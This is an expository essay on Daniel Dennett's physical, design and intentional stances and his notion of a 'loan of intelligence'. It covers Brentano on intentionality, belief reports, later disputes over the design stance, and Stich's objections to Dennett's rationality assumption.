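# Dennett's Intentional Stance, Design Stance and Loan of Intelligence

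## Intentionality and the problem of explaining intelligence

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher of mind who taught for most of his career at Tufts University. Much of his work concerns what people are doing when they explain the behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine by what it believes and wants.

Dennett distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance means working from the thing's physical state and the laws of nature. The design stance means assuming that its parts will perform their functions. The intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and asking what such an agent would do. Dennett also warned that theorists who describe a brain or a machine as full of messages and commands rely on a "loan of intelligence". They assume that something inside it understands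 those messages and commands, and they must eventually explain that understanding in terms of parts that lack it.

In the twenty-page article *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) set out the intentional stance, the design stance and the loan of intelligence. The article responds to an existing dispute over "intentionality", an awkward medieval word.

### Being about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. In their encyclopedia entry *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out that a belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything.

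English speakers tend to hear "intentional" as "on purpose", which is a different idea. Someone who believes that it will rain tomorrow has a belief about the weather, but need not have formed it deliberately; they may simply have looked at the sky. Intentions have intentionality too, since anyone who intends must intend something, but so do memories, hopes and fears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes intending as one specific state of mind with a special role in bringing about action, and intentionality as a feature of a great many mental states. Dennett worried enough about the confusion to capitalize "Intentional" throughout the 1971 article.

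The modern use of "intentionality" starts with Franz Brentano, who took the word from medieval philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wanted to distinguish the subject matter of psychology from that of physics, and he proposed that every mental phenomenon has an object and no physical phenomenon does. To judge is to affirm or deny something, and to love is to love something, but heat and colour have no such object.

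The "in" in Brentano's phrase "intentional inexistence" means "inside". In his 1874 book, he held that the object of a mental act exists within the act itself, whether that object is a sound one is hearing or Pegasus. The phrase has misled many readers. Dennett and Haugeland connect it with things that do not exist, as when a child believes in Santa Claus or a person wants a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. Crane argues in *Brentano on intentionality* that this misreads the 1874 book, and the text supports him. Brentano took up nonexistent objects only in 1911, when he wrote that a thinker must exist but the object of the thought need not, and that thinking of something is therefore at best "quasi-relational".

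There is a real puzzle about how a mental state can be directed at something that doesn't exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar unless Caesar existed, but Ponce de León could search for the fountain of youth even though there was no such fountain, and he was still searching for it rather than for Atlantis.

An obvious objection to Brentano's claim that only minds have intentionality is that sentences and maps are also about things. The usual reply is that sentences and maps derive their meaning from the people who use them. Dennett came to reject the sharp distinction behind this reply, between original and derived intentionality.

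### Why "believes that" resists substitution

In the mid-twentieth century, English-speaking philosophers mostly stopped inspecting mental states directly and studied the sentences that report them. Sentences are public, so people who disagree about minds can examine the same ones. Sentences about belief also have unusual logical properties.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Hesperus and Phosphorus, two old names for the planet Venus. Ava sees Venus shining, knows it as Hesperus, and believes that Hesperus is shining. She has also heard of Phosphorus, but thinks it is another planet, which she cannot see at the moment.

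"Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" are both true, because both sentences are about the same planet. But swapping the names in a sentence about what Ava believes can make it false. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is true, while "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" is false.

Most relations do not work like this. If Jacques Chirac had kicked Lionel Jospin in 2001, he would have kicked the French prime minister, whatever he knew about Jospin's job. Belief differs because a report of what Ava believes has to capture how she takes the world to be, and she thinks of Venus under one name and not the other. She is missing a fact of astronomy, which does not make her irrational. The difference matters for predicting what she will do, because if she is asked to point to Phosphorus, she will fail even though it is in plain view.

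The logician Gottlob Frege suggested in 1892 that a name has a "sense", a way of presenting its object, as well as the object itself, and that belief reports depend on the sense. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine called contexts such as "believes that" referentially opaque. Others call them intensional, with an s, which is a different word from "intentional" but often confused with it.

In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm turned these oddities into a test. Roughly, a sentence reports something intentional if replacing one name with another for the same thing can make it false, or if neither the sentence nor its denial settles whether the thing it mentions exists. For example, "John believes that angels have wings" leaves open whether angels exist. Chisholm argued that no description of behaviour could replace such sentences, and concluded that Brentano had been right to set the mental apart. Quine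 agreed that they could not be translated into other terms, but concluded in *Word and Object* (1960) that talk of belief had no sound basis and that a science built on it would be empty.

Resistance to substitution is an imperfect test of intentionality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, statements of natural law also resist substitution, but laws of nature are not about anything in Brentano's sense. Conversely, "saw" allows substitution, even though seeing looks like a mental state with an object if anything does. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, because Ajar was Gary's pseudonym. Crane adds that the test was never Brentano's, since Brentano was classifying phenomena rather than verbs. Crane suspects that Quine had never read Brentano and took the doctrine from Chisholm.

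None of this did much damage to Dennett's project. In his first footnote, he admitted that his approach to defining the intentional was "apparently slapdash", but defended it by arguing that philosophers agree about particular cases even where they cannot agree on criteria. He was also working on the problem as Chisholm and Quine had left it, regardless of what Brentano had meant.

### Attitudes to propositions

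In "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining", the words after "that" could stand alone as a sentence, true or false. Philosophers call what such a sentence expresses a proposition. The words before "that" name Ava's attitude to the proposition. Attitudes and propositions can vary independently. For example, people can have different attitudes to the proposition that it will rain. A farmer may want it to rain, a couple with an outdoor wedding may fear that it will, and a forecaster may believe that it will without caring either way.

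Belief and desire are the two propositional attitudes that matter most for explaining what people do. The idea of a propositional attitude is more recent than Brentano's book, and Crane traces it to a 1904 paper by Bertrand Russell. Brentano did not appeal to propositions, and held that to judge that it is raining is just to acknowledge the existence of rain.

Everyday explanations of behavior combine beliefs and desires. A man stands under a tree because he believes that it is raining and that the tree will shelter him, and because he wants to stay dry. The explanation needs both. He would stay out in the open if he enjoyed getting wet, and he would have no reason to move if he had not noticed the rain.

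### The problem around 1970

People constantly explain and predict each other's behavior in this way, usually without noticing, and they are right often enough to arrange lunches and share the roads. Dennett pointed out that even hard-headed people, including experimental psychologists, explain and predict animals' behavior in the same way.

But the explanation does not cover how a body of cells and fluids registers that rain is falling, connects rain with getting wet and trees with shelter, and then walks to the right place. It assumes that the man will draw sensible conclusions from what he knows and act on them. That assumption is harmless for someone choosing where to meet him, but nearly fatal for a psychologist, because drawing sensible conclusions is a large part of what psychology is supposed to explain. Dennett called a theory in terms of belief and desire "vacuous as psychology".

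An explanation of understanding is incomplete if it relies on something inside the person that already understands. For example, someone might say that the eye sends a picture to the brain and something in the brain looks at it, or that memory is an archive and something finds the right file. Philosophers call that something a homunculus (Latin for "little man"), an imagined agent inside a system that reads its signals or gives its orders. If the homunculus sees the picture in the way a person sees a tree, its seeing also needs an explanation, and putting a smaller homunculus inside it raises the same question again. Hardly anybody believes in homunculi when asked, but people imply them by the words they use. Dennett collected a few examples, including "volition-emitters" and "librarians in the corridors of memory".

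Behaviourism offered a way to avoid these problems by giving up talk of beliefs, desires and meanings. Behaviourist psychologists wanted laws that connect observable stimuli with observable responses. B. F. Skinner, the best known of them, built a chamber in which a rat learns to press a bar for food, so that an experimenter could relate the presses to the stimuli that controlled them. On Dennett's account, Skinner suspected that claims about belief are too easy to fit to any data. They resemble the answer of the doctor in Molière's play who explains that a powder puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Quine objected that theories relying on opaque phrases like "believes that" do not fit into standard logic. Dennett was describing opponents here, and a convinced behaviourist would no doubt have presented the case more favourably.

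A behaviourist cannot easily define "belief" by behaviour, because behaviour is evidence of one attitude only if we assume another. The man's standing under the tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. We can ask him whether he believes that, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett says this circularity turned Quine against the intentional vocabulary and defeated the psychologist Edward Tolman, who had tried to define such terms by experimental procedures.

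Dennett and Haugeland judged that the strict theories, which banned intentional terms, had failed to predict or explain the intelligent activity of people and animals. They also found that theorists reintroduced these terms, for instance by defining the stimulus as the "perceived" stimulus or the response as the "intended" effect. Dennett argues against Skinner on similar grounds.

Some philosophers still preferred Quine's solution. The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* groups the behaviourists with Paul and Patricia Churchland, "eliminative materialists" who hold that there are no beliefs. Dennett wrote that they "um, espouse" this view because it would have been impolite to say that they believed it.

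A theorist around 1970 could keep belief and desire, which gave good predictions but presupposed an intelligence they didn't explain, or drop them, which avoided that assumption but predicted little outside laboratory experiments. Dennett proposed to keep the vocabulary provisionally, describing a system as if its parts carried messages and then looking for mechanisms that could perform those functions. He wanted to connect the world of persons and reasons to the physical sciences, and so bridge the gap that Brentano had used to divide the mental from the physical.

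### Dennett's texts

Dennett's first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), set out a theory of the mind that drew on the young field of cognitive science. He later explained in *Self-portrait* (1994) that the title gives the proper order of work, with a theory of content (what mental states are about) coming first and a theory of consciousness built on it. *Content and Consciousness Revisited with Replies by Daniel Dennett*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, credits the 1969 book with an early attack on the idea that imagining is looking at inner pictures. It also credits the book with the distinction between the personal level, where a person believes or feels something, and the sub-personal level, where parts of the brain do their work.

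"Intentional Systems" followed in 1971 and set out the stances and the loan of intelligence. Dennett writes in *Overview of my work in philosophy* (2010) that the first half of *Brainstorms* (1978), a collection of essays, amounts to a more detailed theory of content, and that the second half deals with consciousness. He then wrote a book on each subject. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) is entirely about content, and *Consciousness Explained* (1991) starts from his theory of content.

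"Real Patterns", also from 1991, addresses critics' repeated question of whether the beliefs one attributes from the intentional stance are really there. Dennett's answer relies on the notion of a real pattern, a regularity that allows a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list.

Dennett returned to the subject in "Intentional Systems Theory" (2009), a handbook chapter listed in Tufts University's *Publications*. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) gives an evolutionary account of how minds that understand could have come from processes that do not. In May 2023 he published "The Problem with Counterfeit People" in *The Atlantic*, attacking AI systems that pass for human. He died on 19 April 2024, aged 82.

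## The physical stance and the design stance

The physical stance assumes the least of the three. The predictor has to know a thing's physical state and what is acting on it, but everyday knowledge is often enough. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, mentions a cook who can predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. The other extreme is what he calls the "grand and impractical" strategy of Laplace, the French mathematician who imagined predicting the entire future of the universe from its physical state.

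Dennett calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that the physical stance works in principle for anything physical, but it soon becomes hopeless in practice. To predict a chess computer's next move, someone would have to trace the incoming energy through the whole machine until it printed the move, and Dennett thought in 1971 that the number of variables would overwhelm any calculator. People mostly take the physical stance toward a computer when something simple has stopped it from working, such as being unplugged or flooded.

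A prediction from the physical stance can still fail because the predictor measured badly or got the laws wrong. It can also fail if a computer contains a radium randomizer, which would amplify quantum events that nobody could have foreseen. But the predictor can in principle foresee any kind of breakdown, because a fault such as a cracked wire is part of the object's physical state.

### The alarm clock

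Someone predicting from the design stance assumes that the design works and needs to know the functions of the parts, or sometimes only the function of the whole. Dennett calls function a "purpose-relative or teleological" notion, meaning that it concerns what a part is for. For example, a typewriter's bell adds a little weight to the machine, but its function is to warn the typist that the carriage is near the margin.

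Dennett's best example of the design stance is an alarm clock. Almost anyone can glance at one and say when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, or whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips inside. The prediction takes little effort because they assume so much, namely that the clock will keep running, keep roughly the right time, and ring at the time shown on the alarm.

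If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, which is only a few degrees above absolute zero, we can no longer use the alarm setting to predict when the clock will ring, or whether it will. We now need physical details that we could ignore before, such as what that sort of cold does to a battery or a steel spring. Dennett's advice is to "revert to the physical stance".

A flat battery is a less dramatic example. Someone who assumes that the parts will work can't predict from that assumption when they will fail. Dennett allows one exception, for products that manufacturers design to fail after a certain time, because failing on schedule is part of how they function.

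Damage can also make a thing impossible to describe in design terms. Dennett asks how anyone would draw the wiring diagram of an audio amplifier that has partly melted. The symbols on the diagram stand for components with particular functions, and a lump of fused metal and plastic has no function, though a physicist could still describe it.

A badly designed device can fail without being broken. Suppose a mistake in a digital clock's program stops the alarm from sounding on 29 February. Someone who has read the program can predict the silence from the design stance, while someone who knows only what alarm clocks are for will expect it to ring. Dennett's descriptions of the stance fit both predictors. In 1971 he wrote about a person who knows exactly how a computer is designed and follows its program step by step, but the owner of the alarm clock has no such knowledge. So whether someone can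 predict a design flaw from the design stance depends on how much of the design they know.

### Levels of abstraction

People with very different levels of knowledge can use the design stance, because one can describe a design in more or less detail. Dennett's example is a radio engineer's wiring diagram, which has a symbol for each resistor, capacitor and transistor. The engineer predicts what the circuit will do by assuming that each component performs its task, and can ignore what the components are made of. The radio's owner can treat the whole set as a single part whose function is to play the station on the dial.

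The engineer and the owner may both be right about the radio, but the engineer can answer more questions. She can work out how swapping a resistor for a larger one would affect the sound. The owner's understanding of the radio doesn't include resistors, so he can't ask that question.

For a chess computer, the smallest parts considered might be transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or "strategy-generators and consequence-testers", which propose moves and work out what would follow from them. The predictor ignores whatever lies below the chosen level and assumes it works. An alarm clock can be described down to its gears without mentioning what they are made of. This extra detail makes the prediction more precise but requires more knowledge. The prediction is still made from the design stance, because a gear is a part with a function. Someone who asks how fast the gears' brass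 teeth wear down has switched to the physical stance.

A detailed picture is not necessarily a design in Dennett's sense. A photograph of a circuit board may show where every component sits without showing what any of them is for. Dennett applies this to genes in a footnote, where he writes that a gene is a diagram and not a design, but that natural selection favours it because the organism carrying it ends up with a certain functional design.

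### Where functions come from

Dennett required a design to carry information about functions, "intended or observed". This phrase does not address the difficulty that people build things for one purpose and use them for another, and that nobody intended the kidney's function.

Dennett returned to this almost twenty years later in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990). The paper starts from literary criticism, where William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had attacked what they called the intentional fallacy, the idea that an author's intention settles what a poem means. ("Intentional" has its everyday sense here.) Dennett extends the attack to artefacts in general, such as tools and machines.

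One of Dennett's cases is the Antikythera mechanism, an assembly of bronze gears from ancient Greece found in a shipwreck in 1900. He says it was almost certainly an orrery, a model of the motions of the planets, rather than a clock or the machinery for a moving statue. His proof is that it would have been a good orrery, since the calculated speeds of its wheels fit what astronomers of the time knew about the planets.

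A less familiar example is the *cerce*, a device that medieval masons used to build cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc thought it was a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen objected that it would have been too weak for that when extended, and that using it that way would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was an adjustable template.

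Both arguments infer an object's function from what it would have done well. In 1971 Dennett reserved the assumption of optimal design for the intentional stance, but here he needs it before he can make a design-stance prediction, to discover the functions the prediction starts from. Both arguments also seem to end in a claim about what people long ago wanted the object for, so they are odd evidence that the makers' purposes don't matter.

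Dennett's examples of reuse are better evidence. A sad-iron, an old-fashioned solid iron for pressing clothes, now works better as a bookend than as an iron, and an obsolete mainframe computer makes a good anchor for a boat mooring. Someone who tries to invent a new alarm clock may produce something that is at best a new paperweight. He concludes that the inventor is "just another user", who probably knows more than most about the device but can be wrong about what it is good for.

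Dennett thinks that "What is it for?" need not have one determinate right answer. At one point he writes that users decide what things are for, but he concludes the essay by saying that users don't have the final say either, because uses change quickly and users don't know everything.

The design stance also applies to plants and organs. A gardener can predict that heavy pruning will bring denser foliage without knowing any plant chemistry. Dennett holds that natural selection preserves features because of what they do, so a biologist who finds that a bird lays four eggs can start by supposing that four is somehow better than three or five. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that one can always make up such a story. Dennett agrees that a plausible story proves nothing, but argues that these stories lead to further predictions, and that biologists learn most when one of those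 predictions fails. This is a decent defence of the stance as a research method, but the stance is less reliable for someone who needs a correct prediction now, because evolution does not always produce the best design.

He also imagines a world in which engineers had secretly bred some of the organisms. Biologists might never be able to tell which ones, but they could still work out what the organisms' features were good for.

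### One design stance or two

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, argue that Dennett uses the name "design stance" for two strategies. He maintains that designers' intentions are irrelevant to what an artefact is for. Yet he illustrates the design stance with someone who knows how programmers designed a chess computer, and he writes about "Mother Nature" designing organisms. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), he describes reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to find out how it works, as reconstructing the original engineers' reasons.

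Vermaas and colleagues adopt the philosopher John Searle's view that a function is a capacity someone assigns to a thing relative to a purpose. The two strategies differ in who assigns the function.

In the *teleological design stance*, the predictor assigns the functions and assumes nothing about anyone else. For example, engineers who find that a spark from a light switch set off a gas explosion can say that the switch functioned as a detonator, though nobody designed it as one. In the *intentional designer stance*, the predictor assumes that a rational agent with goals and beliefs assigned the functions. An engineer who says that a door buzzer's function is to make a sound normally means that its designers wanted it to make one.

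This changes the order of the stances. Dennett's design stance looks like a middle step because it adds purposes to physics but not beliefs and rationality. The teleological version stays in the middle. The version that refers to a designer comes last, because it requires everything the intentional stance assumes, applied to the designer, as well as functions for the designed thing. In practice, there is also no longer a single order in which to try the stances, because when a teleological prediction fails, one can fall back on physics or try to work out what the designer was thinking.

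Matthew Ratcliffe went further in 2001, arguing that nobody can see nature as designed without first taking the intentional stance toward a designer. If he is right, only the second version remains. Vermaas and colleagues think he goes too far. The gas explosion supports them, because the investigators' explanation does not depend on anyone's plans for the switch.

León and Lawler (2019), in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*, reply that Dennett was never inconsistent, because an assumption can be useful without being true. An engineer studying a competitor's product benefits from asking why a sensible designer would have put a part where it is, even if the part got there by accident. León and Lawler compare this with a position in literary theory on which a text's meaning depends on the intentions one can attribute to a hypothetical author, whatever the real author intended.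 Dennett can therefore recommend thinking about a designer's reasons and still deny that the real designer's reasons determine what an artifact is for.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, and it fits Dennett's willingness to take the intentional stance toward natural selection, which has no intentions. But it doesn't restore the order of the stances, because reasoning about a hypothetical designer is still reasoning about a rational agent.

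The real designer also seems to matter in some cases. Vermaas and colleagues mention online software that puzzles European customers by asking separately for their country and their state. The question makes sense if the designer believed, as seems likely, that customers' addresses include a state. One could attribute the same mistake to a hypothetical designer, but only by guessing what the real designer believed.

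Another of their examples is weaker. Some ancient Babylonian jars contain iron and copper and could have worked as electric batteries. On a rival account, the jars held sacred scrolls, and their makers believed that the metals protected against divine terror. Vermaas and colleagues say that considering the makers' intentions gives more accurate predictions, but those predictions are about what Babylonians did with the jars. If the jars could work as batteries, they would do so whatever their makers believed. León and Lawler make a similar point about the job of archaeology. They admit that Dennett may have to call the jars batteries in some sense, and they think this leaves him open to real criticism.

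Experiments on how people judge functions have produced mixed results. León and Lawler describe a 1999 study by Deborah Kelemen, who told participants about a device that someone had built to stretch shrunken clothes and then given to a friend, who regularly used it to stretch his back. Most said it was for stretching clothes. In a 2002 study by Sergio Chaigneau, an inventor tried to make a mop by fixing nylon strips to a pole, and participants would not call it a mop, because nylon soaks up water poorly. León and Lawler answer that Dennett is mainly recommending a way of reasoning, so it does not matter if people also consider the maker's intentions. This answer is only partly convincing, since Dennett claimed in 1971 that people generally adopt the design stance toward mechanical objects. But the participants were judging what a thing is for, and people can disagree about that while agreeing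 on what it will do.

The dispute therefore weakens Dennett's account of how we discover functions more than it weakens his account of how we predict from them. The owner of the alarm clock can predict when it will ring without thinking about the clockmaker. The best repair, which Vermaas and colleagues themselves offer as an alternative, keeps three basic stances and treats reasoning about a designer as a combination of two, with the design stance applied to the product and the intentional stance to its maker. The design stance then still requires assuming less about the clock than the intentional stance would, even when someone has to use both to make a prediction.

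Neither repair resolves an older objection by Lynne Rudder Baker, as Vermaas and colleagues acknowledge. Baker argued in 1987 that an artefact malfunctions only relative to what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of organisms, the design stance tends to collapse into the intentional stance, but if malfunction is a plain fact about the object, it tends to collapse into the physical stance. Dennett's 1990 essay suggests that he would accept some dependence on interpretation, since he denies that there must be a single right answer about what a thing is for. A cardiologist can still say that a heart has failed, because predicting a patient's circulation by assuming that the heart pumps blood already provides a standard for failure.

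## The intentional stance and the assumption of rationality

Dennett introduced the intentional stance with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and the physical stance was no more practical. A player could still work out the program's best move and expect the program to make it.

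In *True Believers*, Dennett explains how to predict what a thing will do without needing to know what is inside it. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, she works out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predicts that it will do that.

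To show how easily people do this, Dennett asks why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college create and grant degrees whenever it liked. Most of us could give a long answer without having seen anyone try it, and our answers would largely agree, because we can work out what the colleges would have reason to do and how others would then have reason to respond.

### The chess computer and its opponent

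The opponent assumes that the computer will work as its designers intended, as someone taking the design stance might. She also assumes that the design is optimal, and therefore that the computer will choose the most rational move. Dennett uses "rational" to mean only that the design is the best one for the machine's goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, within the rules of chess.

The best move also depends on what information the computer has. It presumably has the positions of the pieces, but it might also have information about its opponent. Dennett imagines playing it himself. He can't see four moves ahead and has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. A computer with that information might set a trap that would be a waste of time against a better player. Dennett has to decide whether the computer has this information before he can predict its move.

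Dennett admits that such predictions are precarious. The opponent may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, or several moves may be equally good. She also can't foresee any weakness in the program from this stance, because she has assumed that its design is optimal.

She may also be worse at chess than the computer. This difficulty has grown, because programs now beat the best human players. A beginner can't usually say which move such a program will make, or she could play that well herself. But she can predict that it will take her queen if she leaves it undefended for no reason, and that she will lose.

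An engineer who wants to improve the program takes the design stance, because she has to know how it generates its moves. A repairman who checks the plug when the machine stops working takes the physical stance. Both can be right about the same computer the opponent is playing against, and one person could play against it, improve it and repair it. Dennett treats the choice of stance as practical. Anyone who finds it silly to reason about a machine's goals can refuse, and "accept its checkmates".

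In 1971 Dennett thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer really had beliefs. A sceptic could call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and still predict the same moves, but couldn't treat them as mere stored data. Dennett gives the example of a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheik possesses the information in it in a sense, but he can't use it to decide anything. The computer has to possess its information in a stronger sense, and Dennett thinks it is a small step from there to calling the information a belief.

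### What a mouse ought to believe

Suppose a mouse sees a cat waiting at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. Nearly everyone would predict that it will go right, including people who know nothing about maze experiments or this mouse's training. According to Dennett, we predict this by attributing beliefs and desires to the mouse. We assume it believes that the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right, and that it wants to eat the cheese and avoid the cat.

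The prediction also needs a little logic. From "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left", the mouse has to get to "I had better not go left". Logicians call this form of inference modus ponens. Dennett isn't suggesting that mice recite logic to themselves. We could instead leave out the "if" belief and attribute a rule that takes the mouse straight from seeing a cat on one side to avoiding that side, and we would make the same prediction. (We couldn't turn every rule into a belief, though, because the mouse would then need another belief about what follows from that one, and so on without end.)

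We can't attribute beliefs to the mouse and leave open whether it will draw any conclusions from them, because then we couldn't rule out that it would run straight to the cat. So the predictor needs the rationality assumption, which says that a system does what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

The basic rule for attributing beliefs is to attribute the ones the system ought to have. In Dennett's more usable version, the predictor should attribute all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. We apply this rule to each other fairly strictly. A man who was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun will struggle to persuade anyone that he didn't know it was loaded.

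The restriction to truths that matter is important. Dennett, for example, doesn't normally know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in a room, although he could easily find out if it interested him. Even with that restriction, the rule leads us to attribute slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things, including important ones.

It also attributes no false beliefs to us. Dennett says that each false belief needs a special history, which consists mainly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because he correctly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones wasn't trying to deceive him. A man who falsely believes there is a snake on the next barstool may be right that he seems to see one and that he is sitting in a bar.

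Without such a history, we hesitate to attribute the belief at all. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist colleague of Dennett's to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the biologist said no. Dennett thinks we would need to hear quite a story before we accepted that the man had really believed rabbits are birds. He doubts that anyone could find an agreed way to count beliefs, but he guesses that the rule for true beliefs would cover at least nine-tenths of what a person believes.

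The predictor attributes desires in a similar way. She starts with the ones a creature ought to have, which for people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Nobody expects a further reason for wanting to avoid pain. She then adds desires for whatever the creature believes is good for it or is the best way to get something else it wants. A desire for something bizarre or harmful needs a special history, as a false belief does.

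### Why beliefs and desires come together

These rules for attributing beliefs and desires depend on each other. We have to know what the mouse wants before we can attribute to it beliefs in the truths that matter to it, and we have to know that it believes the cheese is on the right before we can attribute a desire to go right. The example of the man under the tree raised the same difficulty, which made Quine distrust talk of belief.

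Dennett breaks the circle by assuming that the creature mostly has the beliefs and desires it ought to have. His example is a planet whose inhabitants are as unlike us as possible. They may not run, hide, eat or sleep, and they may sense things by radar. If natural selection has shaped them, we can work out what would help or harm creatures built as they are. We can then estimate which goals would serve their survival and what information they would need to pursue those goals. If their behaviour doesn't fit these attributions, we have to revise them.

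*Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016) argues that Dennett's way of attributing rationality is circular, and that his appeal to evolution doesn't fix this. This is partly right. If we choose a creature's beliefs to make its behaviour look rational, we can't then use the fit between them as evidence that it is rational. But the beliefs we attribute also have to predict what it does next. Suppose a mouse goes right, and we say it believes there is cheese on the right and a cat on the left. If someone swaps the two in full view of the mouse, it should go left. If it keeps going right, something is wrong with what we attributed to it. We could say that it didn't notice the swap, but if we keep making excuses like that, we can no longer make useful predictions.

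### What language adds

A hungry man can say that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, some French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but nobody could work that out by watching him. Dennett also wonders how a creature without language could come to have such a specific desire.

Putting a desire into words can make it more precise. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer never wanted any particular number. We don't usually have to specify a number of beans, but to get what we want we often have to ask for something more specific than we had in mind. Once we ask for it, we have an interest in getting exactly that.

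Beliefs change in the same way when people put them into words. A vague conviction becomes a definite sentence, and other people treat that sentence as what the speaker believed all along. Dennett thinks this makes it too easy to suppose that beliefs are sentences stored in the head. A few beliefs may be rather like stored sentences, but they are a poor model for the rest.

What people say is also very good evidence of what they believe. In the 1971 article, Dennett holds that we could not have the concept of belief unless people mostly believed what they say they believe. This condition usually fits with the assumption that people are rational, but the two conflict when someone sincerely says two things that contradict each other. We must then either take him at his word and attribute irrational beliefs to him, or insist that he is rational and tell him that he doesn't believe what he says.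 Dennett concluded that there was no coherent way to describe such a person in terms of beliefs.

### When the mistakes pile up

Dennett recommends starting from perfect rationality and revising downward. The predictor first assumes that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and has no contradictory beliefs. In practice she needs only the consequences that bear on what the agent is doing at the moment, so she can predict a mouse's behavior without assuming that it believes theorems.

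According to Dennett, we tend to adjust our view of someone's information or goals before we question their rationality as a whole. If a friend doesn't turn up for lunch, we first suppose that he didn't get the message or that something more important came up, not that he knew about the lunch, wanted to come, had nothing else to do, and stayed at home anyway.

Sometimes we have to question the assumption of rationality. Dennett imagines a creature that uses modus ponens on some subjects and not on others. For example, a mouse might draw the right conclusion about cats but never about traps. We can't attribute the general rule to this mouse, so we need a separate rule for each subject where it makes the inference. The more lapses we find, the longer our list of rules gets, and the less we can rely on the mouse to act rationally on its beliefs and desires. In the end we are predicting from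 a list of how this mouse responds to particular things. That list describes the mouse's design, and we are no longer assuming that it is rational.

Dennett sees something similar when an asylum attendant manages a patient who obsessively resists every suggestion. The attendant might tell the patient not to eat in order to get him to eat. This relies on a known pattern in the patient's responses, and Dennett finds it radically unlike the way people normally deal with each other.

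Many agents fall between the patient and a perfectly rational agent. We still attribute beliefs to a mouse after tricking it into a stupid one. A duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching, and we may say that it "believes" the thing is its mother, but we put the verb in quotation marks. We attribute beliefs more hesitantly as behaviour becomes less adaptable.

But Dennett refused to build a fixed allowance for error into the theory of belief. He compared the idea to an "Official Tolerance Rule" in chess, under which a game would still be legal if it contained no more than a certain number of illegal moves. If some poor players make three illegal moves per game on average and nobody notices, they are still breaking the rules of chess, not playing a different game that allows three illegal moves. In Dennett's view, someone who wants to predict what such players will actually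 do should stop talking about chess moves and talk about their tendencies to push pieces of wood around a board. Likewise, someone who wants to predict what believers actually do, including their errors, should stop talking about beliefs.

The comparison works only up to a point. Someone who has watched these players might predict that one of them will try to castle while in check, which is illegal, and that prediction would be hard to state without talking about chess. We can describe a mistake in the language of the game without changing the rules to permit it, and it isn't obvious why we can't do the same with beliefs.

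### Stich and the lemonade seller

The philosopher Stephen Stich pressed this point in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted in Stich 2011). He describes buying a drink from a neighbourhood boy's lemonade stand and getting two cents too little in change. On Dennett's account of how people revise their predictions, we would suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he wants to cheat. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet. He attributes ordinary beliefs and a mistake in reasoning to the boy, and doesn't need to treat him like the patient in the asylum.

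Such explanations are common. Stich imagines an astronaut who has sent his craft into a dangerous spin. The onboard computer may have been down, and he may have miscalculated the control settings by hand. Or he may have seen a nearby asteroid through the window and forgotten to allow for its gravity. An ideally rational agent would have made neither mistake, but we easily understand someone who does.

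Stich's case of Oscar, a safety engineer, shows why it matters whether people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Oscar failed to halt an operation that caused an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent safety engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have known about the entailment, because a mathematician proved the theorem behind it only six months after the accident. If Oscar believed everything that followed from his beliefs, he believed the equation and ignored it. In fact he didn't believe it, which gives him a good defence.

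Stich contrasts him with Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto can't defend himself by saying that he remembered the instruction, was paying attention and saw the light, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would look for a hidden motive. According to Stich, this is because we measure other people against ourselves. We can imagine missing a consequence that nobody has proved, or getting a sum wrong, but we can't imagine doing what Otto says he did. On this view, we become unable to attribute beliefs to people when their irrationality is too unfamiliar to us, not when they fall short of ideal rationality.

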